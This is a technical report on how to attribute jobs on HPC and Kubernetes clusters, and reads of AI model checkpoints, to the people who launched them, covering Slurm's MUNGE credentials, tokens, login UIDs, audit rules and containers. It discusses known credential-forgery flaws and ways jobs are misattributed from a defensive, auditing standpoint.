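# Attributing cluster jobs to the humans who launched them

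## What it means to trace a job to a person

A computing cluster is a set of separate machines, called compute nodes, that share a fast network and work together on problems too large for any one of them. Such systems range from a few nodes to tens of thousands, according to *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AI developers train their models on clusters and often run them there afterwards. Many people share each cluster, but few of them ever work on a compute node directly. Instead, a user logs in to a separate machine called a login node and submits a program with a list of what it needs, such as 64 nodes for ten hours. That program is called a job, and it runs later, on one or more compute nodes, without the user present.

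The scheduler is the software that accepts jobs, queues them and starts them on machines. Many scientific computing centres use Slurm and many commercial AI platforms use Kubernetes, and the two carry the submitter's identity quite differently. Slurm users submit jobs with the sbatch command. According to the *sbatch* manual page from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, the command exits as soon as the script has reached the scheduler and has a job ID. The script may then wait in the queue for some time, so its owner may well be asleep when it starts.

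A training job produces weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and periodically saves a copy of them called a checkpoint. A large checkpoint can take up terabytes, so the software usually splits it into many files, called shards. Anyone who copies all the shards has the weights. RAND, a US research organisation, has described weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work because they embody its spending on data, algorithms and computing, and because a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

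People and software use a cluster through accounts. An account has a name, a set of permissions and, on Unix systems such as Linux, a number called the user ID (UID). Unix systems label files and running programs with the UID, not the name. A credential is what someone presents to use an account, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a short-lived token. A service account belongs to software rather than a person, and an automation account is a service account that starts jobs by itself, on a schedule or after a change to some code. An audit log records who asked a system for what, and when, but the "who" is nearly always an account. A trace is the chain of records that leads from an event, such as a file read, back to a person.

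### A read at 02:14

A researcher named Maya submits a job at 18:05 on Friday and goes home. At 02:14 on Saturday, 64 compute nodes read a 1.4 TB checkpoint, stored on the cluster's shared storage as 280 files of 5 GB each. To whom should that read be attributed?

Maya is the obvious candidate because she submitted a job on the same cluster eight hours and nine minutes before the reads, but that is all that connects her to them so far. Her job may have waited behind other people's work and started just before the reads at 02:14. It may just as well have finished by ten in the evening, or still be in the queue. The reads may instead have come from a nightly evaluation that an automation account starts for her team, or from somebody with a copy of her key. The number of reads is also unclear. There were 280 file openings if the nodes divided the files among themselves, or 17,920 if every node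 opened every file. Either number could be normal for a job that loads a model.

### Six links

The chain from a person to the storage their job reads has six links: the person, their account, the login session, the job submission, the running processes and the file read. Each link should leave a record, and each record must share some value with the next. Otherwise the investigator can't join the two, even if both logs are intact.

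| Link | Record it should leave | What ties it to the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Registration entry: name, working contact address, dates of joining and leaving | Account name |
| Account | Directory entry: account name, UID, permissions, with the date of every change | Account name or UID |
| Login session | Login log: account, the particular key or password, source address, times of connection and disconnection | Session number, or failing that account, machine and time |
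| Submission | Scheduler record: job ID, account, time, the script itself | Job ID |
| Running processes | Log on each node: job ID, UID, process number, start and end | Node, process number and time |
| File read | Log from the node or the storage: file, time, node, UID, amount read | (end of the chain) |

Much of this follows advice that scientific computing centres worked out when they began to share users. In *A Trust Framework for Security Collaboration among Infrastructures*, Chadwick, Gaines and colleagues (2013) set the minimum as the ability to identify the source of every action and the individual who initiated it. They asked centres to keep timestamps and the initiator's digital identity for each connection, authentication (the check of a credential), authorization "including identity changes", and disconnection. Identity changes matter for jobs because a job does not simply continue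 the login it came from. The scheduler is a privileged program that acts on behalf of users, as Guo and colleagues point out, and it must start Maya's script under Maya's account hours later. If it starts the script under another account, the log must record the switch.

In their guide to implementing the framework's second version, Stevanovik and Neilson say every control point should log enough for an investigator to build a unique path back to the user. They single out web portals used to submit jobs, whose operators must keep a complete audit trail at the portal, presumably because the cluster behind it may have only the portal's own account to record.

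The middle of the chain is easy to establish. SchedMD's accounting documentation for Slurm lists job name, user name, allocated nodes, start time and completion time among the basic facts the scheduler can store, and its manual for the query command describes jobs by the UID that launched them. So on a Slurm cluster with accounting switched on, an investigator can quickly learn whether Maya's job held those 64 nodes at 02:14. This doesn't prove that her job read the files, because other processes can run on the same machines.

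The two ends of the trail are harder to establish. On most of these clusters, the compute node's operating system enforces file permissions, not the storage, and Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine able to mount the file system would control all the data on it. A UID in a record of file reads is therefore only as trustworthy as the node that supplied it. Guo and colleagues also consider it unreasonable to install forensic tools on every compute and storage node, so the investigator has only what the cluster was already logging. At the other end, people leave and logs expire. Stevanovik and Neilson advise centres to keep logs only as long as they need them, since privacy law often restricts the blanket storage of everyone's activity. If a theft is discovered a year later, the login log may already be gone.

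### Whose credential, whose request, whose code

Even with all six records in hand, "who read it?" can mean three different things.

Tracing a job to a person can mean identifying whose credential the system accepted. Logs record this directly, but it is easy to read too much into them. Miller, Donnelley and Karp, in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, describe ordinary access control as tagging each action with the user it "allegedly" serves. "Allegedly" is accurate because a key proves only that whoever used it had it. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, an account by the mathematician who led the University of Bath's response to a 2020 intrusion, notes that an administrator holds only the public half of a user's login key. The administrator cannot find out whether the user protects the private half, or even which machines it is stored on.

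Tracing a job to a person can also mean identifying the requester, the person who asked for the job, whichever account it runs under. If a thief submits work with Maya's key, the thief is the requester even though the credential is hers. If the nightly evaluation did the reading, the credential belongs to an automation account, and the requester might be the engineer who set up the schedule two years ago or the colleague whose code change triggered the run on Friday evening. Chadwick and colleagues require a human individual to answer for everything a software agent does. This rule is sensible, but it assigns responsibility in advance, so a centre can comply with it without being able to say who caused a particular run.

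Tracing a job to a person can also mean finding out who wrote the code that ran. According to Guo and colleagues, users of large clusters often share software between teams and build on open-source packages with many dependencies; one data-mining package they mention has 150. Containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs, can hide their contents from some auditing tools. Suppose that a library in Maya's job contains malicious code that searches for checkpoints. It would read the files under her UID, inside a job she submitted from her own login session. All six links would hold and the trace would end at Maya, even though she knew nothing about the malicious code. To get further, the investigator would need the script, the version of each library and the exact container image, none of which is an identity record.

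A trace that identifies only the credential used to launch a job is still useful, because the investigator learns whom to talk to first and which key to revoke. But someone else may have used Maya's key, and even if she launched the job herself, she may not have intended what it did.

### Attribution is not authorization

Attribution establishes who did something, which is a separate question from who was authorized to do it. One login usually serves both purposes, so people tend to assume that a system with good permissions will also have good traces.

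Controlling who can read a file is separate from identifying who did read it. Suppose an evaluation team shares one account, eval, and only eval may read the checkpoint. Five people know the password. The permissions keep everyone outside the team out, but the log entry for 02:14 shows only eval, so the investigator has five candidates. If everybody instead has a personal account, anyone on the cluster may read the checkpoint, and the storage system logs each read with a UID, the investigator can get an account name in minutes. The account's owner broke no rule, though, because everyone was allowed to read the checkpoint.

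Miller and colleagues trace this split back to the design of access control. Systems that check a list of permitted users record well whom to blame but do little to limit damage, because even a game of solitaire runs with all the powers of the person playing it. Another approach is to issue unforgeable tokens, each of which gives its holder access to one thing. This limits damage because a program gets only the few tokens it needs, but a plain token carries no name, so nobody can tell from the log who used it. Their protocol, Horton, puts a logging intermediary on each side of every request. If Alice wants to share with Bob her access to something of Carol's, Carol issues Bob a separate route labeled with his identity. Carol can then hold Bob responsible for how he uses it, and revoke his access without affecting Alice's. A system can therefore both limit damage and identify who is responsible,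 but someone has to build in the attribution at the point where one party passes access to another.

They add that blaming and suspending people after the fact works well only if the system has already limited attackers to damage that someone can repair. Their example is a wiki, where other users can undo a vandal's edits. Nobody can undo the copying of a checkpoint, so attribution can't replace tight permissions on model weights, however good the trace.

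### Who needs the answer

Investigators of a suspected theft have the clearest need to trace jobs to people. Guo and colleagues list insiders among the threats to these systems, including people who already have the privileges they need. An insider with permission to read the weights causes no failed logins or refused requests, so investigators may have little evidence beyond the record of who read what. That record can also clear people, which matters if 40 researchers had access and one of them is under suspicion.

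Auditors want to know in advance whether a job could be traced to the person who launched it. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapted 60 controls from NIST's general catalogue to high-performance clusters, and gave the safeguarding of AI models as one reason to secure them. A control in that catalogue, reproduced on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page, requires audit records to establish an event's type, time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of any "individuals, subjects, or objects/entities" involved. A record that names only a service account would seem to meet this requirement. An older NIST rule, which CSF Tools' *03.03.02* page quotes beside its replacement, was stricter, requiring that the actions of individual users be "uniquely traced to those users". NIST's glossary is similarly inconsistent in defining accountability. Most of its definitions refer to tracing actions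 to an "entity", but one refers to tracing them to "individuals who may then be held responsible". An auditor who wants jobs traced to people therefore has to specify that. Stevanovik and Neilson's checklist includes a practical step towards this, which is to document and test how to follow an event across the logs to a user.

Incident responders have a more urgent use for attribution because they want to stop one person's jobs and leave everyone else's running. In May 2020, intruders broke into academic supercomputers in Europe, apparently with stolen login credentials. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* reported that at least a dozen organisations had to disable their systems. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reported that users of ARCHER, the UK's national machine, could not log in or submit work, but jobs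 already in the queue would continue to run. Blocking a person's access does not stop the jobs they have already submitted, so a responder needs the link from account to job to find and stop them.

Bath's cluster, Balena, had 400 users. On 12 May, Davenport's team identified one account with onward access to it. They took the cluster offline the next day and kept it offline until 22 May. Everyone who had been active on it between 3 and 15 May had to change their university password, and Davenport concedes that the team should have been clearer about which users were affected. He resisted a reset for all 25,000 people at the university, which he says standard practice would have called for. Better attribution might have meant fewer password changes. It would probably not have prevented the nine-day outage, because nobody knew how the intruders had gained root (full administrative control).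 Another site affected by the attack had also found a file that was probably a toolkit for manipulating logs, and an intruder with root and such a toolkit can rewrite the records used to trace jobs.

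## Keeping the Unix user ID attached under an HPC scheduler

High-performance computing (HPC) centres built their schedulers around ordinary Unix accounts. On a cluster that runs Slurm, the only thing that ties Maya to her job after 18:05 on Friday is her Unix user ID (UID), say 5012. Slurm stores 5012 with the job, starts the job's processes under it when machines come free, and writes it to the accounting database. Her password, key and login session stay on the login node. A trace through Slurm is therefore sound only if 5012 belonged only to Maya on every machine that night and nobody else could get Slurm to accept that number.

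### One person, one number

The first step in SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* is to synchronize clocks, users and groups across the cluster. Most sites synchronize users and groups with a directory such as LDAP, a network service where every machine looks up account names and numbers. Some older clusters use NIS for the same purpose.

Job submission can fail when two directories give the same person different user IDs (UIDs). On the Slurm mailing list, Navin (2025) described a cluster that took its accounts from NIS but had a new login node that took them from LDAP. Root could submit jobs from the new node because root is UID 0 on every Linux machine, but ordinary users could not because their UIDs differed between the two directories. In 2021, a user told SchedMD that sbatch had refused his job with a message about an invalid account. He suspected that Slurm was holding his UID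 from the head node, 1007, which differed from his UID on the cluster.

A refused job does little harm, since its owner complains the same day. A user ID that belongs to different people in the two directories is worse. Suppose 5012 is Maya in LDAP and Piotr in NIS. When Maya submits a job from the new login node, Slurm receives 5012 and the cluster runs the job as Piotr, with his permissions. Unless something reveals the mismatch, such as a group ID that doesn't fit, no error appears and the accounting row lists Piotr instead of Maya.

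Only the user IDs of the people and of Slurm itself have to match across machines. In *Munge UID/GID variation across cluster(s)*, Lyn (2017) asked SchedMD about the account that runs MUNGE, the service that checks identities for Slurm, and was told that this account's user ID could vary between machines as long as the key was the same.

Reusing a number causes the same confusion across time. If Maya leaves and an administrator gives 5012 to a newcomer, Lena, any tool that translates numbers to names will show Lena's name beside Maya's old reads. Lena also becomes the owner of any files Maya left on the storage. Control IA-4 in NIST's general catalogue requires an organisation to prevent the reuse of identifiers for a period it chooses. A site that keeps its logs for two years could choose 90 days and still comply, even though a number could then be reused while the logs still contain its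 previous owner's activity. Linux supports more than four billion UIDs, so a site has no good reason to reuse one. It should also disable a leaver's directory entry instead of deleting it, so that 5012 still translates to Maya's name.

When five people share a login, such as the evaluation team's eval, the user ID on a job is correct but doesn't show which of them launched it. The server for SSH, the usual program for remote logins, may have logged which key each person used, but that distinguishes them only if each has their own key and no two of them were logged in when the job was submitted. Under NIST's guidance, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 IA-2 Mappings*, organisations "may require unique identification of individuals in group accounts", but the guidance does not oblige them to. A better arrangement is for people to log in under their own names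 and then switch to eval with sudo, a command that runs a program under another account and logs both names.

NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, the public draft of Special Publication 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), would require multi-factor authentication (MFA, which adds a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone) to get into the system. Users could then move between nodes without it as long as they keep the same identity, but "changing identities within the system should also require MFA". This helps attribution because it creates a new record of the person at the point where the UID stops identifying them. However, it covers only people who switch identities through a program that requires the second factor. Someone who already has root can start a process under any UID without authenticating again.

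The draft advises that people with root access use separate general accounts for ordinary user jobs, though they may still schedule maintenance, such as a rolling upgrade, as root. If a site follows this advice, a root job that opens a checkpoint stands out. If administrators do their own research as root, such a job looks normal, and UID 0 doesn't identify which administrator launched it.

The May 2025 draft adds nothing specific to clusters to NIST's general controls on identifying users and managing identifiers, so a site can't cite it as requiring UIDs to match across machines. Guo and colleagues published the final version in May 2026, and an auditor should take the exact wording from it.

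The draft recommends tools such as tmux, which keep a user's programs running after the connection drops, and notes that sites often set the reauthentication timeout to infinity. A job submitted at 18:05 on Friday may therefore come from a login on Tuesday, and an investigator who searches only Friday's login records could wrongly conclude that Maya was not on the system.

### From sbatch to the running process

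The controller, the program that manages Slurm's queue, usually runs on a different machine from the one where Maya types her command, so its operating system can't identify her. It also can't trust what her copy of sbatch sends, because she could have altered that copy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote MUNGE to deal with this. On a cluster that uses it, a submission goes as follows.

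1. Maya runs sbatch on the login node. The kernel, the core of the operating system, labels the process with UID 5012.
2. sbatch asks the MUNGE daemon on the same machine for a credential. (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.) The daemon gets the caller's UID and group ID from the kernel, not from sbatch.
3. The daemon seals both numbers, with the time, under a secret key that every machine in the cluster holds, and returns the result to sbatch.
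4. sbatch sends the job and the credential to the controller.
5. The controller passes the credential to its own local MUNGE daemon, which checks the seal and returns 5012. The controller queues the job under that number.
6. When nodes come free, the controller instructs the Slurm daemon on each of them to start the job. This daemon runs as root, so it can start a process under any account, and it starts Maya's script under 5012.
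7. The accounting database keeps a row for the job under the same number.

According to the MUNGE manual page, a credential can safely pass through an untrusted client because any change to it invalidates it. It also expires after a set time, so clocks have to agree. Slurm's MUNGE plugin (Grondona, *auth_munge.c*) treats the UID as valid only after MUNGE has verified the credential, and otherwise substitutes a "nobody" value.

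The plugin also reads the address of the machine where MUNGE made the credential. This could show an investigator which login node to look at, but according to comments in the code, the address is useless if it is a local one and is always 0.0.0.0 on systems that use only IPv6. While the controller still has a record of the job, the command `scontrol show job` also displays the submitting machine and a session number from it. Few other values link a Slurm job directly to a login session. The session number comes from the user's own sbatch process, so it is a lead to check against the login node's records.

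Maya's MUNGE credential expires long before her job starts. While the job waits, her identity is an entry in the controller's saved state, and anyone who can write to that state can change whose job it is. According to the Slurm configuration manual, log and accounting files may also have to belong to SlurmUser, the account that the controller runs under. Whoever controls SlurmUser can therefore probably edit the evidence too, unless the site copies its logs to a machine outside the cluster.

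An investigator can read the accounting row afterwards with the sacct command, which the University of Michigan lists in its user guide. The UID is worth requesting as well as the user name, because the job's processes and files carried the UID. Michigan's guide also gives a command that prints a job's script, but it works only while the controller keeps the job in memory, which by default lasts a few minutes after the job ends. A site that needs scripts for longer must configure Slurm to store them in the database.

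The controller's log records requests to change a job as well as to create one. An investigator needs these records when somebody has altered a job between its submission and its start. Madzlan (2015), in *uid=4294967294 when scontrol update*, quotes a normal line in which UID 1260 updated job 4275962. He had written to SchedMD because other updates had the UID 4294967294, which belonged to no user, so those lines would not have identified who made the change.

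### Other ways to prove a UID to the scheduler

Slurm has not required MUNGE since version 23.11. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* describes a built-in replacement, auth/slurm, which creates and checks credentials much as MUNGE does, also with one key on all the machines. Version 24.05 added a key file that can hold several keys with expiry dates, so an administrator can replace a key without restarting the whole cluster at once. This helps attribution because a stolen key works only until the site stops accepting it.

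The plugin has an option, use_client_ids, for clusters that have no consistent set of UIDs. With it, Slurm takes the user's identity from the machine where the request began. This avoids Navin's problem, but identities then depend on the login node's account list, so an investigator needs that list as it stood on the day the job was submitted.

Slurm also accepts JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are short signed texts that contain a user name and an expiry time. Web portals and scripts use them to submit jobs from outside the cluster. A user can create one with a single command, and it lasts 30 minutes by default. Until it expires, anyone who has a copy can submit jobs as that user from any machine that can reach the controller. The controller checks only the token's signature and expiry time, and no kernel confirms the submitter's UID.

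SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* states, "The power to create JWTs is the power of root on a cluster." Root and SlurmUser can create a token for any user. A site may put a proxy in front of Slurm that logs people in by any method the site chooses and submits their jobs with one token valid for every user, adding each person's name to the request. Or it may trust an outside login service such as Keycloak or Microsoft's Azure AD, whose key can then sign tokens for any user. In all these arrangements, the job runs under Maya's UID and its accounting row looks the same as one for a job authenticated through MUNGE. But the evidence that Maya was involved is in the log of the proxy or login service, so somebody has to keep that log for as long as Slurm's.

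Slurm reads the user name from one field of an outside token. SchedMD's example for Keycloak uses preferred_username, but the OpenID Connect standard, which defines that field, warns applications not to rely on it being unique. If people can edit their own preferred_username in the login service, they may be able to submit jobs under someone else's name.

In *Question about JWT authentication* (2021), SchedMD advised one site to limit tokens by preventing users from creating their own and having a trusted script issue them according to the site's policy. Such a script can log each token it issues and the name of the person who requested it.

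HTCondor, a scheduler that research institutions often use to pool their machines, verifies identity differently. When a user submits a job on the machine that holds the queue, HTCondor can have the user's program create a directory in a particular place and then check which UID the kernel recorded as its owner. For submissions from other machines, a site can issue each user a signed token that names the user and can limit what the token allows, for example to viewing the queue. As with Slurm's tokens, anyone who can read the signing key can make a token in another user's name.

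The larger difference comes when the job starts. HTCondor compares a label on the submitting machine with one on the machine that will run the job, to check whether both use the same UIDs for the same users. If the labels match, the job can run under the submitter's UID. If they don't, HTCondor runs it under a generic account such as nobody, and the job's file access is then tied only to that account. HTCondor's job records still contain the submitter's name, and on such a site they are the only way to trace a process back to a person.

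### Who can submit as someone else

Root can use sbatch's --uid option to submit a job under another user's account, and often has good reasons to, such as testing why that user's job fails. The manual, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Problem with sbatch*, gives the example of root running a job as a normal user on machines open only to root. The command rejects the option when ordinary users try it.

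Root can also use sudo to run sbatch as Maya, and SchedMD prefers this. In *submit non-root jobs in rootonly partition* (2020), SchedMD's staff explained that --uid required them to manipulate the MUNGE credential and exposed root's settings to the job. Slurm's accounting row names Maya either way, but the two methods leave different traces elsewhere. With sudo, the kernel reports Maya's UID to MUNGE because the process is running under it, so Slurm can't detect that she didn't type the command. However, sudo logs both names, the command and the time on the login node. With --uid, an investigator depends on something else having recorded what root was doing.

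SlurmUser can also submit jobs as any user, since it can create tokens for any user and owns the controller's state. Sites sometimes guard this account less carefully than root because it looks like an ordinary service account.

The largest group is everyone who can read the shared key. SchedMD instructs administrators to put the key on the controller, the database machine, every compute node and every machine from which users submit jobs, and to make it readable only by the account that runs MUNGE. A cluster with 500 machines therefore has at least 500 copies. Anyone with root on any of those machines, including a forgotten test node, can create a credential containing any UID, and the controller will accept it. A verified credential containing UID 5012 thus shows that it was created on some machine with the key. To conclude that Maya's process requested it, one also has to know that none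 of those machines was compromised.

### Two flaws that weakened the record

In February 2026, the maintainer of MUNGE announced a flaw in versions 0.5 to 0.5.17 (Dunlap 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). Someone with an account on a machine that ran MUNGE, even without root access, could extract key material from the daemon's memory and then forge credentials for any user. That included root, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2026-25506 Detail*). A security auditor had found the flaw and reported it privately, and Dunlap knew of no attacks.

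A flaw like this badly undermines attribution because a forged credential passes every check. The controller would have queued the intruder's job under 5012, the nodes would have run it under 5012, and the accounting row would have named Maya. The sending address in the credential doesn't help because the forger can fill that in too. However, forging a credential doesn't automatically create a matching history on the login node. If the records there are complete and contain no session of Maya's and no sbatch process under her UID at 18:05, that is good evidence that she did not submit the job, at least if the site doesn't also accept tokens.

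Version 0.5.18 fixes the flaw, but installing it does not cancel a key that someone has already copied, so Dunlap told sites to generate new keys after patching. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares research computing between US institutions, warned its members that changing the key meant stopping MUNGE across the whole cluster, which affects running jobs that need to authenticate. It let each site choose when to do this based on its tolerance for risk, so some sites may have patched promptly but kept the old key for weeks. The date of the new key is therefore the one that matters for tracing a job. OSG also said that the flaw affected only sites running Slurm with MUNGE, and not those that use only HTCondor.

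The older flaw, CVE-2022-29500, was in how Slurm used MUNGE credentials, which proved who had created them but not what request they were for. MUNGE rejects reused credentials, but each daemon tracks only those presented on its own machine. Someone who obtained another account's credential while it was still valid could attach it to a different request, and Slurm would attribute that request to the other account. SchedMD warned that an ordinary user could impersonate SlurmUser this way, and SlurmUser can submit jobs as anyone.

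The repair, *Prevent credential abuse* (Bartkiewicz, 2022), adds a tag that ties each credential to the type of message it accompanies and, in many cases, to the UID of the account that should receive it. Slurm's records from before the repair are weaker evidence than those from after it. As the patch stood in May 2022, even the repaired version accepted credentials without the tag unless the administrator set the block_null_hash option, so that old and new versions could work together during an upgrade. A site could easily have forgotten to set the option afterwards.

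The repair also stopped root from starting interactive jobs under another user's name with srun, the command for running programs directly on the nodes, as DRW GridOps reported in April 2023 in *srun fails with --uid flag* (2023). To do this, srun had to begin as root and change to the other UID partway through. The controller could not reliably predict when, so it could not determine which UID to tie the credential to. After nine attempts at a fix, SchedMD removed --uid from srun and from salloc, which reserves nodes, in version 23.02.5. It left the option in sbatch and in Slurm's web interface, where the exchange of messages is simpler. DRW's staff did not mind, since they had been using sudo instead.

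### The login UID, and why a job may lack one

When Maya uses sudo to become eval, her process takes eval's UID and loses her own, 5012. Linux can also keep a login UID, which it sets when somebody logs in and doesn't change when the process switches accounts. Child processes inherit it. If Maya logs in, becomes eval and runs sbatch, the login node's audit log can show a process with eval's UID and a login UID of 5012. The login UID can also distinguish five evaluators who share one account, or three administrators who all work as root.

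The login user ID is set by pam_loginuid, a module of PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules), which Linux programs use to check users and set up their sessions. Grubb's manual page, *pam_loginuid*, reserves the module for programs through which people or scheduled tasks enter the system, such as the SSH server and the cron and at daemons. Administrators must not add it to sudo or su, because it would overwrite the original ID with that of the account the user had just switched to.

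Slurm does not send the login UID with the job. A MUNGE credential identifies the submitting process by its UID and group ID, so in the example above it shows only that eval submitted the job. The Slurm daemon on the compute node starts at boot, before anyone logs in, so its login UID is unset, which Linux represents as 4294967295. The job's processes inherit this unset value. An audit record of Maya's job opening a checkpoint would normally have her UID, 5012, and no login UID.

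This can keep the reads out of the log entirely. Many standard sets of Linux audit rules record an event only if the login UID is set and belongs to an ordinary user, to leave out the constant activity of system services. On a compute node, such a rule skips every batch job. An administrator who tests the rule by logging in and opening a file will see the event recorded, and may never notice that batch jobs are missing.

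A login UID inside a job can also be wrong. If an administrator starts the Slurm daemon by hand from a login session, instead of through the system's service manager, the daemon and every job it launches inherit the administrator's login UID. Linux also allows a process without special privileges to set its login UID once if it is unset, so a job that starts without one could give itself another user's.

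Slurm's UsePAM setting can change this. As Ryan (2018) explained on the Slurm mailing list, it sends the jobs that Slurm launches through PAM. A configuration file that the site must supply determines what happens next. In March 2026, rarias (2026) enabled the setting on a machine at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, in *Set UsePAM=1 in slurm.conf*. Slurm's helper program on the node called a PAM service named "slurm" for the job's user, failed to set up the user's credentials, and never started the job's tasks. Suspecting that the PAM file for Slurm was missing, rarias undid the change.

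Talirz (2023), in *SLURM disregards LDAP configured via SSSD*, got Slurm to recognize users from his site's directory by turning on UsePAM and linking Slurm's PAM file to the SSH server's. He wasn't thinking about audit logs, but SSH's PAM file usually includes pam_loginuid, as the compute node's file printed in the thread *Issues with pam_slurm_adopt* does. If a site copies his solution, its batch jobs should therefore have a login UID.

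That makes the audit rules work, but it doesn't always identify the person who launched the job. PAM gets the user from Slurm, so the module records the account that the job runs under. If Maya submitted the job as eval, the login UID is hers on the login node but eval's on the compute node. To recover her name, an investigator must find the sbatch process that submitted the job, which is possible only if the site audits sbatch on the login node. A site can also use a small plugin to have sbatch copy the login UID to the job's comment field, but the plugin runs in a process that the user controls, so a dishonest user could tamper with the value.

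### SSH sessions and containers on the node

Users sometimes connect by SSH to a node where their job is running, usually to see why it is slow. Their commands run under their UID alongside the job, but Slurm didn't start them. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* documents a module that turns away users who have no job on the node and attaches everyone else's session to their job, so that Slurm counts the resources the session uses and ends it when the job ends. Despite the similar names, the module is unrelated to UsePAM, a point Hadrian (2017) had to ask SchedMD about in *setting up slurm pam module on RHEL7*.

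Attaching a session to a job sometimes involves guesswork. If Maya has two jobs on the node and connects from a login node, the module usually can't determine which one the session belongs to, so by default it picks the newest. On systems with the current version of Linux's process-grouping feature, it picks the job with the highest ID, which SchedMD concedes may not be the newest. A read from that session still carries the right account but may carry the wrong job ID. Root always gets in, and a common configuration also lets administrators bypass the module.

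Without the module, an action on a node may not belong to any job. In *pam_slurm_adopt*, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI hardware, warns customers that the compute nodes in its Slurm product accept SSH by default from version 8.0. Until the customer configures the module, anyone whose key is on the system can log in to any node and start work outside Slurm. A read at 02:14 under UID 5012 might then come from a node where Maya had no job.

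An SSH session normally has a login UID, but a batch process normally doesn't unless the site has turned on UsePAM. So if the audit log has two processes with UID 5012 on one node, and only one has a login UID, that one probably came from a person at a keyboard.

Containers can translate the UID again. HPC centres mostly use container software such as Singularity (now Apptainer), which by default runs programs under the user's own UID, so the trace is unaffected. Other software, such as Podman, can give the user a private set of UIDs inside the container. Maya can then be root, UID 0, there, while the kernel and the storage still treat her as 5012. If a program in the container switches to another account, it appears outside under a different UID, perhaps a little over 165,000, from a range that the administrator has reserved for Maya. No directory links those numbers to people, so the investigator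 needs the file that assigned the ranges, as it stood on that node on that date.

The container's private user IDs must never reach MUNGE, or jobs can be attributed to the wrong user, as GHui (2022) found. As an ordinary user called rsync, GHui started a Podman container, became root inside it, and submitted a job using a copy of Slurm and MUNGE set up in the container. That root had only rsync's permissions on the host, but the job ran on the cluster as root. In another test, the user tom switched to jack inside the container and submitted a job that Slurm recorded as jack's.

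The underlying problem seems to be that the cluster's MUNGE key was exposed, though someone on the list blamed containers in general and recommended Singularity. A MUNGE daemon inside a container uses the container's user IDs, but the controller accepts its credentials only if the daemon has the cluster's key. GHui's container evidently had the key, so somebody had put it where an ordinary user could use it. On a site that guards the key properly, the controller would have rejected GHui's credentials.

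Maya's job can also read files for other people without any change of UID. If it opens a network port, for a notebook or a model server, whoever connects can make it read files under UID 5012. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, 2024) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory restricts such connections. When one process tries to connect to another, a firewall looks up which user owns each and allows the connection only if the owners match or the listening program's owner has opened it to a project group. The laboratory separates users' processes, files and graphics processors in a similar way. A few gaps remain, including direct traffic over the fast network that links the nodes, but these controls make it much less likely that a read under Maya's UID served somebody else.

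### Checks on whether the UID can be relied on

An administrator can do most of these in a day, and should repeat them after every upgrade.

- Export the list of names and UIDs from every login node, compute node and controller, and compare them. Look for a name with two numbers and, more urgently, for a number with two names.
- Take the oldest log the site keeps and pick ten UIDs from it. The directory's history should give one person for each on that date, including people who have left.
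- List the accounts that more than one person can log in to, then check whether the login records can separate those people.
- Find every copy of the MUNGE or Slurm key, including copies in container images and backups, and check who can read each one. If the site runs MUNGE, the version should be 0.5.18 or a vendor's patched equivalent, and the key should be newer than the patch.
- Write down who can become root or SlurmUser and who can sign tokens. Submit a test job as a colleague by each of these routes, with the colleague's consent, and see whether any log outside those people's control identifies the real submitter.
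- Submit a job that prints its UID and its login UID and opens a harmless test file. Repeat this over SSH on the same node, and again from inside a container. Compare what the job printed with the accounting row and with the node's audit log, and if the batch read is missing from the audit log, look for a rule that requires a login UID.
- Try to SSH to a node where you have no job. If it lets you in, a UID and a time on that node do not establish that a job did the reading.

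## Recording who created a Kubernetes job

Suppose Maya's organisation runs Kubernetes instead of Slurm. She submits the same training job at 18:05 on Friday, and 64 nodes read the same 280 files at 02:14 on Saturday. Her Unix user ID, 5012, no longer helps trace the job to her, because Kubernetes doesn't use it. Kubernetes identifies people by username, and only when they make a request. Its own software then creates the job's processes under other identities. Maya's name may appear in only one log entry, so tracing the file reads to her depends on the site keeping that entry or copying her name somewhere else.

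Every request to a Kubernetes cluster goes through a program called the API server, which checks who is asking and whether they have permission, and then stores the result as an object. Jobs and pods are both kinds of object. A pod is a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together on one node. A training job on 64 nodes usually has 64 pods.

### Users and service accounts

Kubernetes has no list of its human users. According to Kubernetes' *Authenticating*, it relies on a separate service to manage them and accepts the username in any credential it trusts. If the credential is a certificate, the username is in the common-name field, so Kubernetes treats anyone with a valid certificate for "maya" as maya. If it is a token from the organisation's login service, an administrator chooses which field Kubernetes reads as the username. Slurm handles outside tokens the same way,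 but Kubernetes' default field should be unique to each person.

A username in a Kubernetes log is therefore only text. To link it to a person, an investigator needs the login service's records from that date or a list of the certificates the site has issued. Kubernetes 1.36 cannot revoke certificates, so if Maya leaves, or someone copies her certificate and its key, the certificate will work until it expires.

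Kubernetes manages service accounts, each of which belongs to a namespace, a named partition of the cluster's objects. Every pod runs under a service account. Most users don't choose one, so Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default. If Maya and Piotr both work in a namespace called research, their pods authenticate to the API server as `system:serviceaccount:research:default`. A service account's token also works outside the cluster, so a request with that username may not come from a pod.

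### Why the UID does not identify anyone

Engineers ran into this problem when they tried to connect Kubernetes to Slingshot, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's high-speed network for supercomputers. Slingshot lets programs bypass the operating system and communicate directly with the network card. Its driver uses UIDs and group IDs to decide which programs may join which virtual network. This works under Slurm but fails under Kubernetes, as *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) explains.

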